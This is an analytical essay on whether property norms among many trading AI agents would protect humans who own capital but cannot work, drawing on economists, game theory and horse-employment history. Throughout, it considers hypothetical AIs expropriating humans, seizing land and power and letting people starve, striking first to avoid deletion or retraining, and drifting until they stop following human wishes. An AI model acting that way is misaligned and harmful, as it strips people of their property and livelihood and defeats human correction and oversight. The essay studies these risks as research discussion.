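# Whether property norms among trading AI agents would protect humans who have nothing to offer

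## The situation in question and the ideas needed to discuss it

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to human property once AI systems do all the useful work. Humans would still own land, shares and bonds, but nobody would pay for their labour, and the AIs would be far more capable than they are. AIs that trade with one another need rules about who owns what, and the dispute is over whether those rules would also cover humans. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the hopeful answer in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared humans in such a future to people choosing a country to retire in, who have few skills to sell there and so care mostly about whether the locals obey laws that protect their savings.

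### The scenario

The starting point is full automation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define the technology behind it as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Wages would then no longer be the main way people get a share of what the economy produces. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), use the example of a worker with two hands, who gains little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulate capital, workers therefore become scarcer relative to capital and wages rise. Robots that can swing the hammers would end this effect, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, would rise towards 100 per cent. The only humans who still had an income of their own would be rentiers, who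 live on income from property rather than work.

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, and the host Daniel Filan described the scenario in more detail in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP. It is set in about 2100. There are many kinds of AI, each with desires that persist from one transaction to the next. AIs worked alongside people for some decades because they were smarter in some ways and less smart in others, and during that time they came to rely on human contracts and courts. They now earn wages and own property. Humans own property of every kind except the AIs themselves, including land, chip makers, data companies and ordinary firms.

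A woman might hold shares in a chip factory that AIs designed and run, and spend her dividend on food from an automated farm. Nobody at the factory or the farm needs her, and she keeps her dividend only as long as the AIs honour her title to it. Economic forecasts often leave this out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that Trammell and Patel silently assume that everyone will respect private property claims indefinitely and at unlimited scale. That assumption is in doubt here.

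The scenario also assumes that there are several AIs with different goals and that none can overpower all the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to destroy humanity if anyone builds it soon, question this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They find it plausible that one AI would use an early lead to dominate its competitors, or that several AIs would merge, though they call the matter hard to judge. A single ruling AI would need no property norms, so the debate matters only if several AIs share power.

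### What "nothing to offer" can mean

"Nothing to offer" can mean that a person has no useful labour, no property, or no power to retaliate. Lack of property is a large but separate problem. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. A rule against theft gives such people nothing to live on, however faithfully AIs follow it. They would depend on charity or redistribution, such as the universal basic income and publicly provided stakes in capital that Growiec and colleagues survey. Redistribution requires a government that can still make the owners of capital pay.

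The debate about property rules is mostly about people who own something but can neither work usefully nor retaliate. These two weaknesses do not always go together. A serf grows the lord's grain but cannot punish the lord, while insurgents may produce nothing and still make an occupation too difficult to sustain. Assadi made the point about insurgents on AXRP, suggesting that humans could at least wreck some things that AIs value, but he did not rely on it. Filan replied that AIs might also be far better at guarding their possessions.

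A model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the economist Thompson, helps to show the effect of each weakness. In it, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that humans own. The AI gains most if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, less if it pays the market price, and least if it steals and humans punish it. It therefore trades as long as the threat of punishment is credible.

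Thompson then removes the punishment and finds other restraints on the AIs. Humans can flee to a rival AI and produce for it instead. If they cannot flee, an AI that expects to collect from them for years has reason to leave them enough to keep producing. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity may have to pay in advance, because humans can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, leaving no surplus to steal.

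All of these substitutes depend on human output. The shareholder in the chip factory has no output to withhold, and the factory would be just as productive after an AI seized it. She might move her capital out of a predatory AI's reach if she saw the danger in time. Otherwise, only punishment can protect her, and someone else must carry it out because she cannot.

### Property norms and repeated games

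Other AIs are the candidates for that job, and a property norm might lead them to do it. A property norm is a shared rule about who may use what. The parties keep it because most of them expect the others to keep it and to act against those who break it. The idea owes much to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts, Hume thought that property rests on a convention to leave everyone in peaceful enjoyment of what they have acquired. No formal agreement is needed, because each person keeps to the convention out of self-interest, given that the others do too, much as two men rowing a boat fall into the same stroke without exchanging promises.

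Thomas Hobbes, a century before Hume, thought that such restraint would collapse without a state to enforce it. Course notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) present his reasoning as a choice that two people face, where each can take the other's goods or leave them alone. Each does best by taking while the other does not. The second-best outcome is that neither takes, the third is that both do, and the worst is to be robbed while taking nothing.

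Suppose two traders meet each morning to swap closed crates, and either can hand over an empty one.

| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 1, B gains 5 |
| A cheats | A gains 5, B loses 1 | both gain 0 |

If two agents meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating an honest partner earns 5 instead of 3, and cheating a partner who also cheats earns 0 instead of a loss of 1. Both therefore cheat and earn nothing. This is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no party gains by changing only its own conduct.

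In a repeated game, the same parties meet again and again, so either can reward or punish today's conduct later. In this example, each meeting has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. Each trader delivers until the other cheats, and from then on never delivers to that partner again. If the chance of meeting again is p, steady honesty earns a trader an average total of 3/(1 − p), which is 30 when p is 0.9. Cheating earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore does at least as well as cheating when p is at least 0.4, even without a court or mutual affection.

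In a large population, the punishment usually comes from third parties. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, describes law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with whoever is being dominated, so that a robber who is stronger than the victim still faces a much stronger crowd. Anyone who wants to break this arrangement has to recruit a majority without being reported, and everyone they approach risks punishment for listening. Grace thinks the mechanism is not specific to humans and works for any group of agents in which none is more powerful than all the others combined.

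But the same mechanism can support very different rules. Add to the two traders an old man who has goods worth 4 and who neither trades nor fights. A trader who robs him gains 4. If the other trader would then refuse to deal with the robber, the robber also loses a partnership worth far more, but if the other trader doesn't mind, the robber loses nothing. Both patterns are equilibria. Under the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, patient players who keep meeting can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure if all the others worked against them. The old man could secure nothing, so the theorem allows both a rule that protects him and one that ignores him.

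### Focal points and takeoff speed

When several rules would each hold once established, the parties often settle on a focal point, which is a rule or outcome that each party chooses because it expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. The booth's only advantage over many other places is that it comes to mind.

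Both sides of the debate use the idea of a focal point. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, holds that the focal point AIs would inherit from human society is security of property for everyone. Grace is more hopeful than not about law, but warns that the line between humans and machines is also conspicuous, so AIs could settle on it as the limit of the law's protection. In Grace's view, a population of many different robots and human-machine mixtures would be safer for humans because it would blur that line.

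Which of these is more likely depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, many AIs have time to acquire assets and form habits in human markets, while in a fast one, a single system might surpass everyone before it had any reason to join those markets. Assadi accepts that an AI able to kill all humans and build whatever it needs by itself would have no self-interested reason not to steal everything.

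Assadi thinks this case is unlikely. His estimate depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, AI that improves its own software can set off accelerating progress. Assadi gives even odds that r has recently been above 1, but only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that this acceleration will happen, because the supply of chips could not grow during a sudden burst and AIs would have to generate all their own training data. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

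### Self-interest and care

AIs might also leave human property alone because they care about humans. That would protect people even without property norms, and it is one of the hopes behind work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The question here is what would happen if such care were absent or too weak to matter. Hanson thought this was the better question. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he advised people to worry less about what future robots want than about whether robots and humans share a law that both accept.

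Even someone who is confident about alignment has a reason to ask this question. Assadi said on AXRP that he expects the first AIs to be quite easy to align, but he also expects their values to drift over later generations, as people and AIs build and copy new ones. He wants secure property to be in place by then.

Human examples make the two sources of protection hard to tell apart. Majorities do not plunder the elderly or the left-handed, but Grace points out that this is poor evidence for the strength of law, since most people would not rob them even if it were perfectly safe. Hanson wrote in *Let's Not Kill All the Lawyers* that robots which grew powerful gradually, under a law shared with humans, would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees. This comparison has the same weakness, because retirees have children and friends. Assadi himself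 is reluctant to rely on the analogy because humans have special norms about the old. Grace suggests looking instead at groups whom most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that these groups fare much better than they would without law, though she says she has not looked into it extensively.

### Possible outcomes and the main views

Humans might keep their property. Even if their share of the world's wealth shrank, a small share of a vastly larger economy might still cover their subsistence cost (what a human must spend to stay alive) many times over. They might instead lose their property by force, if AIs seized the land and the factories, or lawfully, through new taxes and amended statutes or a long run of bad investments and unequal bargains. Legal continuity means that today's titles, contracts and courts survive into an economy run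 by AIs, amended but not replaced. It would rule out seizure but not the slower, lawful loss.

Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment, whether by force or by a change in the law. Selective expropriation takes from one group while everyone else's property stays protected. Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs could take humans' property in this way while still respecting one another's.

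The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs with the right to own property and make contracts would find many small trades with humans more attractive than conflict. Others who rely on trade appeal to comparative advantage, which a producer has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if others make everything faster. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on such trade. He uses the precedent argument, which claims that AIs would not rob humans because each AI would fear being robbed next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything humans have. Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects that humans who entered the new economy owning all its capital would lose their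 position by default, even if nobody used violence against them.

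## The view that trade itself would protect humans, and the case of the horse

Some economists doubt that humans would ever have nothing to offer. If AIs gain by trading with people, they have a reason to keep those people alive and let them keep their goods. The theory of comparative advantage implies that such gains can exist even when machines are better at everything. A small example shows how much these gains would help people feed themselves.

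### What comparative advantage does for a wage

Suppose that in an hour a human can make 1 unit of good A or 2 units of good B, while an AI can make 1,000 units of either. To make one unit of B, the AI gives up one unit of A, but the human gives up only half a unit, so she has the comparative advantage in B. If they trade each unit of B for three quarters of a unit of A, she can work for an hour, sell 2 units of B and receive 1.5 units of A, instead of the 1 she could have made herself. The AI gives up 1.5 units of A instead of the 2 it would have given up to make the same goods, so each side gains half a unit of A.

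But the AI will never give more than 1 A for a B, because it can make a B itself by giving up 1 A, so she can earn at most 2 A an hour. If she needs 3 A to stay alive for every hour she can work, she starves even when she makes the best trade open to her. Comparative advantage guarantees that trading is better than not trading, but not that either gives her enough to live on.

People who fed themselves for thousands of years could fall short in this way because AIs would compete with them for the same inputs. A field that grows food could hold solar panels instead, and once AIs bid for it, the price of food goes up even if farming has become more efficient.

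Progress in AI could raise or lower her wage, and hope for human wages depends on AIs improving more at some goods than at others. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster at making both goods, it still gives up one A for each B it makes, and the most she can earn stays at 2 A. If it improves only at A, and can make 3,000 A or 1,000 B in an hour, it gives up 3 A for each B, and she can earn up to 6 A, twice what she needs.

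The example leaves out the resources an AI would use in dealing with a human, who may be slow and whose work may need checking. If explaining the job to her takes computing time worth 2 A, the AI has no reason to hire her. The example also assumes that she can refuse. An AI that can force her to make B, or seize her materials, need not offer her anything in exchange.

### Trade as a reason for peace

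In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that, given the right laws, the prospect of trade could itself discourage force. Their model treats humans as one player and AIs as the other. The AIs can plan, have goals that partly conflict with their owners' goals, and have some chance of winning a fight but no certainty of it. Under present law they are property. A company may delete or retrain a system whose goals it dislikes, and the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a motive to strike first.

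Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other and get on with its own aims.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what peace would have given them. This result depends on how the payoffs rank, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real payoffs might rank differently, and say they chose this ranking partly because it is the hardest to escape.

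A treaty would not help, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A simple right for AIs not to be deleted would not help either. Humans would still make the AIs work for them but treat them less harshly, which amounts to giving them part of the 5,000. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience better than revolt, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. A total of 5,000 can cover both, but if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work.

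Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and courts could enforce the deal because it is small. Each completed deal is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to make another. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

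This calculation gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only raise the number of deals required, but if future gains are discounted enough, no number of deals is sufficient. As with the two traders and their crates, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − p), where p is the chance that each deal is followed by another. This exceeds 5,000 only if p is above 0.9994. A side that sees a one in a thousand chance of trade ending after each deal values the whole series at 3,000 and does better to attack. With billions of small contracts, the risk per deal could be tiny, so the argument may still hold, but both sides must expect trade to last a very long time.

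Each side must also expect the other to keep the peace, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium even in the repeated game. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

The evidence cited for this view comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence that trade causes goodwill, though it measured votes rather than violence. In both cases, each group had something the other could buy.

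*AI Rights for Human Safety* acknowledges that AIs might trade with humans for land or minerals alone, but only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would last only if human labour were worth something. Salib and Goldstein expect machines to eventually become more efficient than humans at every task, so they rely on comparative advantage for the long run.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers. It could look after its own servers better than any human could, but steering repair robots would take computing time away from the search for primes. It therefore hires humans to do the work and gives them vaccine formulas in return, which it can produce easily. The bargain makes sense if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. But Salib and Goldstein concede that if it is short of energy, it would do better to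 seize the power stations and let people starve, because human workers use energy too.

The difference between the two shortages may not last. An AI that wants more chips can build more chip factories, and these need land and electricity. Over a few decades a shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of things that humans also need.

### Restraining a predator by withholding output

When the AI in Thompson's model is too strong to punish, only the prospect of losing future output restrains it. Let S be the AI's gain in the year it takes everything, and s its gain in each later year, when people have fled to a rival AI or have stopped producing much. Let T be its yearly gain if it takes only a share and leaves people a reason to carry on. Finally, δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values next year's gains compared with this year's. Taking a share is at least as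 good for the AI as taking everything when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output that robbery destroys, and the right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets in the first year by robbing. Suppose humans produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI could take 60 tonnes every year, or it could rob them of all 100 tonnes once and get 10 a year after that. It takes 60 a year if 90δ is at least 40, so δ must be at least about 0.44.

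Thompson expects AIs to pass this test easily, since a program with backups has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies ahead. Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, hoping to make them less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI a more destructive robber.

The same condition fails for the shareholder in the chip factory. An AI that leaves her 40 per cent of the proceeds collects 60 a year, while one that takes everything collects 100 this year and every year after, because the factory runs just as well without her. Since s equals S, the left-hand side is zero, and the condition fails for every value of δ. Patience protected the zinc producers, but it makes taking her share more attractive, because the AI gains another 40 in each year that it cares about.

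Thompson's bleakest case draws on research on bandits and their trading partners in precolonial west central Africa. The AI must pay in advance for anything humans produce beyond subsistence, and it gets only one chance to deal with them. It pays if β ≥ I/E, where I is its gain from ignoring humans, E is its gain from trading with them, and β, which is below 1, is the discount factor for having to wait for delivery. If the AI has no use for anything humans make, E is no larger than I. I/E is then at least 1, which is more than β, so the AI pays nothing.

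In Thompson's model, the AI leaves humans alone because Thompson assumes that robbing them would yield less than ignoring them, since people who produce almost nothing are not worth the effort. That assumption holds for subsistence farmers on land that nobody else wants, but not for people who own chip factories.

Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to human resources. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, and humans might pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But a self-sufficient AI need not be indifferent. It can do without human labour and still want the land under people's houses, and paying it to stay away works only if it cannot simply take the money.

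### The rise and fall of the working horse

Working horses are the best-known case of labour that machines made worthless. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to them in 1966, but economists have thought poorly of the comparison since mass unemployment failed to arrive. The essay *learning more from horse employment history* defends it, and begins with the long period in which machines increased demand for horses. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations.

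*You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the American horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Tractors and lorries then replaced the animals almost completely. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives a total of almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Most farms that still worked their animals in 1956 used them for less than ten days that year. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, but nearly half by 1956, when most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

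Horses had a comparative advantage throughout. The example in *learning more from horse employment history* has a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried for one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. A farmer who has both should therefore plough with the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily keep, the farmer does better to get rid of the horse. The same shortfall appeared in the earlier example, where the wage was 2 A and the living cost was 3 A.

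Cheaper goods did not save the horse either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. In a discussion below the essay, its author came to think that the costs of shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time had mattered more, and the tractor lowered none of these. The author granted that this weakens the comparison with humans, because AI could lower the cost of almost everything people need, though land is the obvious exception.

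### Whether human labour is different

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that humans will avoid the horse's fate because they and AIs are imperfect substitutes. Two kinds of labour are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute for people, however good it is. Each human who does economics then frees AI capacity for software, so humans produce more as AIs multiply. Tabarrok thinks that engines, by contrast, outperformed horses by about the same factor at every task.

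The history of the tractor does not fit this last claim. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) describes early tractors as huge machines that could plough but not work among growing crops. The first model that could work among crops without ruining the rows went on sale in 1924. In 1940, four fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Horses and tractors were thus imperfect substitutes for decades, until better designs closed the gap. Something similar could happen with AI. Tabarrok warns that if robots catch up with people at physical work while progress in intelligence stalls, AIs would come closer to being perfect substitutes for people.

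Imperfect substitution does not guarantee a living wage. Tabarrok accepts that the price of what humans make could fall faster than their output rises. Two of his critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Matthew Barnett, agree that human labour would keep some value, but think wages could still fall below subsistence. In Barnett's model, billions of AI workers join the labour force while machinery and good factory sites remain limited, so each worker adds less. Investment in machinery would eventually push wages back up, but not all the way if the good sites run out.

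Tabarrok replies that technology and capital will make humans more productive, as tractors did for farmers but not for horses, which cannot drive them. But a person with better equipment must still compete for the same money with a fully automated process. In a rough model sketched below *learning more from horse employment history*, human labour becomes obsolete if the technology that assists people improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year while full automation improves by 10 per cent or more.

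Tabarrok's remaining argument is that humans own the AIs and will spend part of their new wealth on things that other humans make. Albrecht develops this further and argues that human labour would become worthless only if none of the money anyone spends went to human workers at any stage of production. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and human work made up at least 30 per cent of the value of the rest, human workers would still earn at least 4.5 per cent of all income. That might be plenty in a vastly larger economy. Albrecht also cites experiments in which buyers paid more for an artwork if others could not have it. The increase was 44 per cent for human-made art but only 21 per cent for AI-made art.

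Philip Trammell, a co-author of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, doubts that such preferences would last. According to Albrecht, Trammell makes a comparison with Coca-Cola. The original drink once had half the American soda market, but it now has less than a fifth because new drinks kept appearing. AIs could likewise keep inventing goods that compete with whatever humans make.

Trammell and Albrecht disagree about the tastes of human buyers. Nothing suggests that an AI would pay extra for a concert or a haircut because a person provided it. In a scenario where AIs own themselves and earn their own wages, demand for human work comes mainly from people who live on income from property, and they can pay for it only as long as AIs respect that property. The argument that human labour will stay valuable because rich humans will buy it therefore depends on humans staying rich, so it can't be used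 to show that they will.

### Labourers and owners

Horses also differ from humans in that they never owned themselves. They earned no wages and could not turn down a job or move to a better employer. The standard argument for trade compares each party's gains with what it could get on its own, but a working horse could not choose to be on its own. A person who can refuse bad terms is in a stronger position, but being able to refuse does not ensure that she can support herself. In the example with goods A and B, the human who declines to trade makes 1 A an hour and still needs 3.

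In a working paper on the obsolescence of the horse, Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, emphasizes land and argues that neither trade nor competition between superintelligent AIs is likely to save humans. Keeping something alive after it stops being useful means giving up whatever else the land that feeds and houses it could have produced. People were fond of horses, and still keep many for pleasure, but they were not willing to set aside huge areas for horse feed forever. AIs with their own goals would be under the same pressure, even if they bore humans no ill will. This is also a problem for Thompson's idea that people could flee to a rival AI, since a rival would gain nothing by taking in refugees whose upkeep costs more than their work is worth.

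The figures support Lowenstein about how large the pressure was. A grown farm horse ate the crop from about three acres each year. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that American horses and mules consumed the harvest of 93 million acres in 1915 and needed only 5 million by 1960. Most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had grazed also went to other uses, chiefly feeding dairy cows and beef cattle.

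But farmers could turn hayfields over to other crops because they owned the fields. Lowenstein's argument applies directly to AIs that already control the land and the power stations. Where humans own the land, an AI with a better use for a field has to rent it, buy it or take it. If it rents or buys, the scarcity of land makes the human owner rich enough to live well without doing any useful work, even though the same scarcity ruins human labourers. If it takes the field, it gets the same harvest without paying rent.

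The gains from trade give an AI no reason to choose one of these options over another, because a useless owner adds nothing to the harvest. Assadi looks for a reason to pay her in the AIs' dealings with one another. What happened to horses is a serious warning to anyone who expects to live by working, but it is much weaker evidence about people who live on rents and dividends, because horses never owned property.

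## The view that AIs' own need for property law would protect humans

An AI that gains nothing from a human owner might still leave her property alone because robbing her would harm its dealings with other AIs. Robin Hanson outlined this idea in a 2009 essay on law and values. He divides the future into two periods. In the first, robots are only somewhat better than people, and people should want them to be as capable as possible because capable robots make good trading partners. The comparison with retirees choosing a country applies to the second, when robots are far more capable than people. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, even a modest income would buy a comfortable life in such a rich world.

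Hanson was arguing against his students, who wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and easy to kill, and against experts at a workshop, who wanted robots with the right values. He replied that someone choosing a new country would not look for weak neighbours or study their answers to a values survey. He allowed that newcomers' values matter if they could vote to overturn the law, which is a large exception if the newcomers are robots that will outnumber humans. Hanson's hope also depends on the robots using the same law with humans as with each other. The essay doesn't explain why they would have to, though later writers have tried to supply a reason.

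### Peaceful obsolescence

Matthew Barnett expects humans to become economically obsolete without a war. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. AIs whose goals differ from ours would instead campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but would mostly work within existing institutions.

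Barnett calls the result peaceful disempowerment, which he defines in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) as humans losing most of their relative wealth, prestige and influence without being attacked. He compares this to the decline of the landed aristocracy, an example he takes from Beren Millidge, who draws a much gloomier lesson from it. Industrialisation ended the aristocrats' dominance, but many of them stayed rich or grew richer because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett's definition excludes cases where AIs steal humanity's wealth, so it describes a good outcome without showing that it is likely.

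In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that AIs would not treat humans as humans treat wild animals, for three reasons. People can negotiate and make agreements even if they produce very little. They might also enhance themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. And AIs may develop norms against harming less capable agents, because today's AIs will one day be the less capable ones. Barnett adds that a group becomes less worth attacking as it loses influence, and gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's plans. That is a good reason not to fight humans for power, but a weaker reason not to take their land, because a field is just as useful when its owner is powerless.

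Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the same discussion that norms would hold among agents who follow them only out of self-interest. Byrnes argued that nearly all humans want to fit in with their culture and will punish the one per cent who don't, even when doing so is against their own interests, but that if everyone belonged to that one per cent, the police and judges would be corrupt too. Barnett replied that property and contract are products of cultural evolution, and that people follow them because cheating usually fails. Where cheating works, it spreads, as it did when students began using ChatGPT for their homework. That example also shows how quickly a norm can weaken once people gain by breaking it, so it gives humans little reassurance if AIs would gain by robbing them.

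Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century. He considers it highly likely that humans will at some point trade with AIs that do not share their exact values. Neither estimate covers whether humans would keep their property. He imagines that things could go wrong after humans retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles. The AIs' values would then drift until the AIs stopped following human wishes.

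Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Trammell, adds a reason for AIs to join human institutions early. Humans start out with the capital and the computing power, and for a while they are also better at manual work. AIs could build their own economy in a desert, but they would grow faster if they leased factories and bought electricity from people. AIs that stayed in the human economy would therefore outcompete those that left, as long as its rules were not too burdensome.

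Patel compares the AIs to taxpayers who support the old. An American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly a fifth of it to old people, most of them strangers. Few would volunteer that much, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or moving abroad. If the rate were 99 per cent, many might leave, and Patel thinks AIs would do the same if humans taxed them that heavily or denied them the right to work. (Pensioners also vote, so they may not be a good guide to how AIs would treat people without power.)

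The early advantages that Patel lists would fade as AIs acquired their own factories and power stations. *On Owning Galaxies* names Patel among those who think property rights will survive the arrival of vastly superhuman AI, and attributes the belief to a lack of imagination. That is a fair criticism of anyone who takes legal continuity for granted, but Patel gives a reason to expect it. That reason applies mainly while AIs still need what humans own, whereas Assadi's argument is meant to work afterward.

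### The precedent argument

According to Assadi, AIs that divide work among themselves would need property for two purposes. Property determines who may use what, so that a homeowner need not go from door to door every evening looking for an empty house. It also rewards effort. A restaurant owner who keeps the profits has much more reason to clean the floor than one who may lose the restaurant tomorrow.

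Suppose a coalition of AIs takes everything humans own. Every other AI learns that the law does not protect an owner from a stronger party. It becomes less sure of keeping its own possessions, so it works and invests less. Because AIs then produce less, even an AI that is never robbed finds less to buy. If these losses are larger than an AI's share of the loot, it does better to leave humans alone and to help stop anyone who won't. In Assadi's view, this restraint does not depend on affection, shared values, equal strength or trade, so it can cover even humans who live entirely off what they own and have no useful skill.

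Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights and would easily win a war. Fellow feeling explains part of their restraint, but he thinks the most important reason is that a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere.

A trillion dollars shared equally among about 340 million other Americans comes to roughly 3,000 dollars each. Someone with a 300,000-dollar house would lose on average if the seizure raised the chance of losing the house by more than one percentage point. But if everyone outside Alaska were certain that the taking would stop there, the added risk would be zero and each of them would simply gain 3,000 dollars. The precedent argument therefore depends on the size of the added risk, which game theory can help to examine.

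Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, pointed out two ways humans would be in a weaker position than Alaskans. Alaskans own guns and would inflict losses on invaders. Other Americans can also easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but AIs that do all the useful work might see no such likeness between themselves and people who do none.

Assadi uses the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for his lines about not speaking out when the Nazis came for others, to show that the danger can spread to those who feel safe. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others. But Niemöller learned this only after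 misjudging where the persecution would stop. The precedent argument would protect humans only if AIs saw the danger beforehand.

Assadi also argues that AIs would not need human instincts to value property. Humans were hunter-gatherers for most of their history, and hunter-gatherers had little property. Their groups expected a skilled hunter to share the kill, and ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. Secure property came later, and Assadi infers that it comes from the logic of living and working in large societies. If so, AIs in a complex economy would have the same reasons to adopt it. This supports the claim that AIs would have property norms, but it does not show whom those norms would cover.

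### Three rival focal points

Even if AIs inherit a rule that protects every owner, they might replace it. Assadi considers three alternatives, which would limit property to a single supreme AI, to agents with superhuman powers of coordination, or to AIs in general.

His argument fails if a single AI becomes supreme. He thinks this is unlikely, both because he doubts there will be a software explosion and because he thinks machine abilities develop too unevenly for one system to leap ahead of everyone at once. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI abilities also go together, but in a different pattern. Around the start of 2026, models that could solve olympiad mathematics problems still struggled to book a flight. Such gaps can close quickly, but as long as they close at different times, AIs will need human partners for a time. During that period, AIs could acquire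 property and come to depend on human law. They would have much less time to do so if the period lasted only a few years rather than the few decades that Filan and Assadi imagined.

AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rules, because such rules exist to solve coordination problems. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties fail to agree when each has something to hide, or when neither can bind its future self. AIs could show one another their code, but this would help only a little, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one of the builders could hide a back door in it.

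Assadi also denies that agents who coordinate better will rob those who coordinate worse. Amazon uses legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't seize his cart. Following Katja Grace, Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. Humans can, so AIs could at least include them in the simpler forms of trade and property. Filan suggested that future AIs may have forms of cooperation that humans cannot learn, just as ants cannot learn to trade. Assadi answered that some AIs would probably lack these abilities too, and would object to a rule that excluded everyone without them. But a government that Amazon does not control protects the ice-cream seller, and the AIs that coordinate best might themselves be the government.

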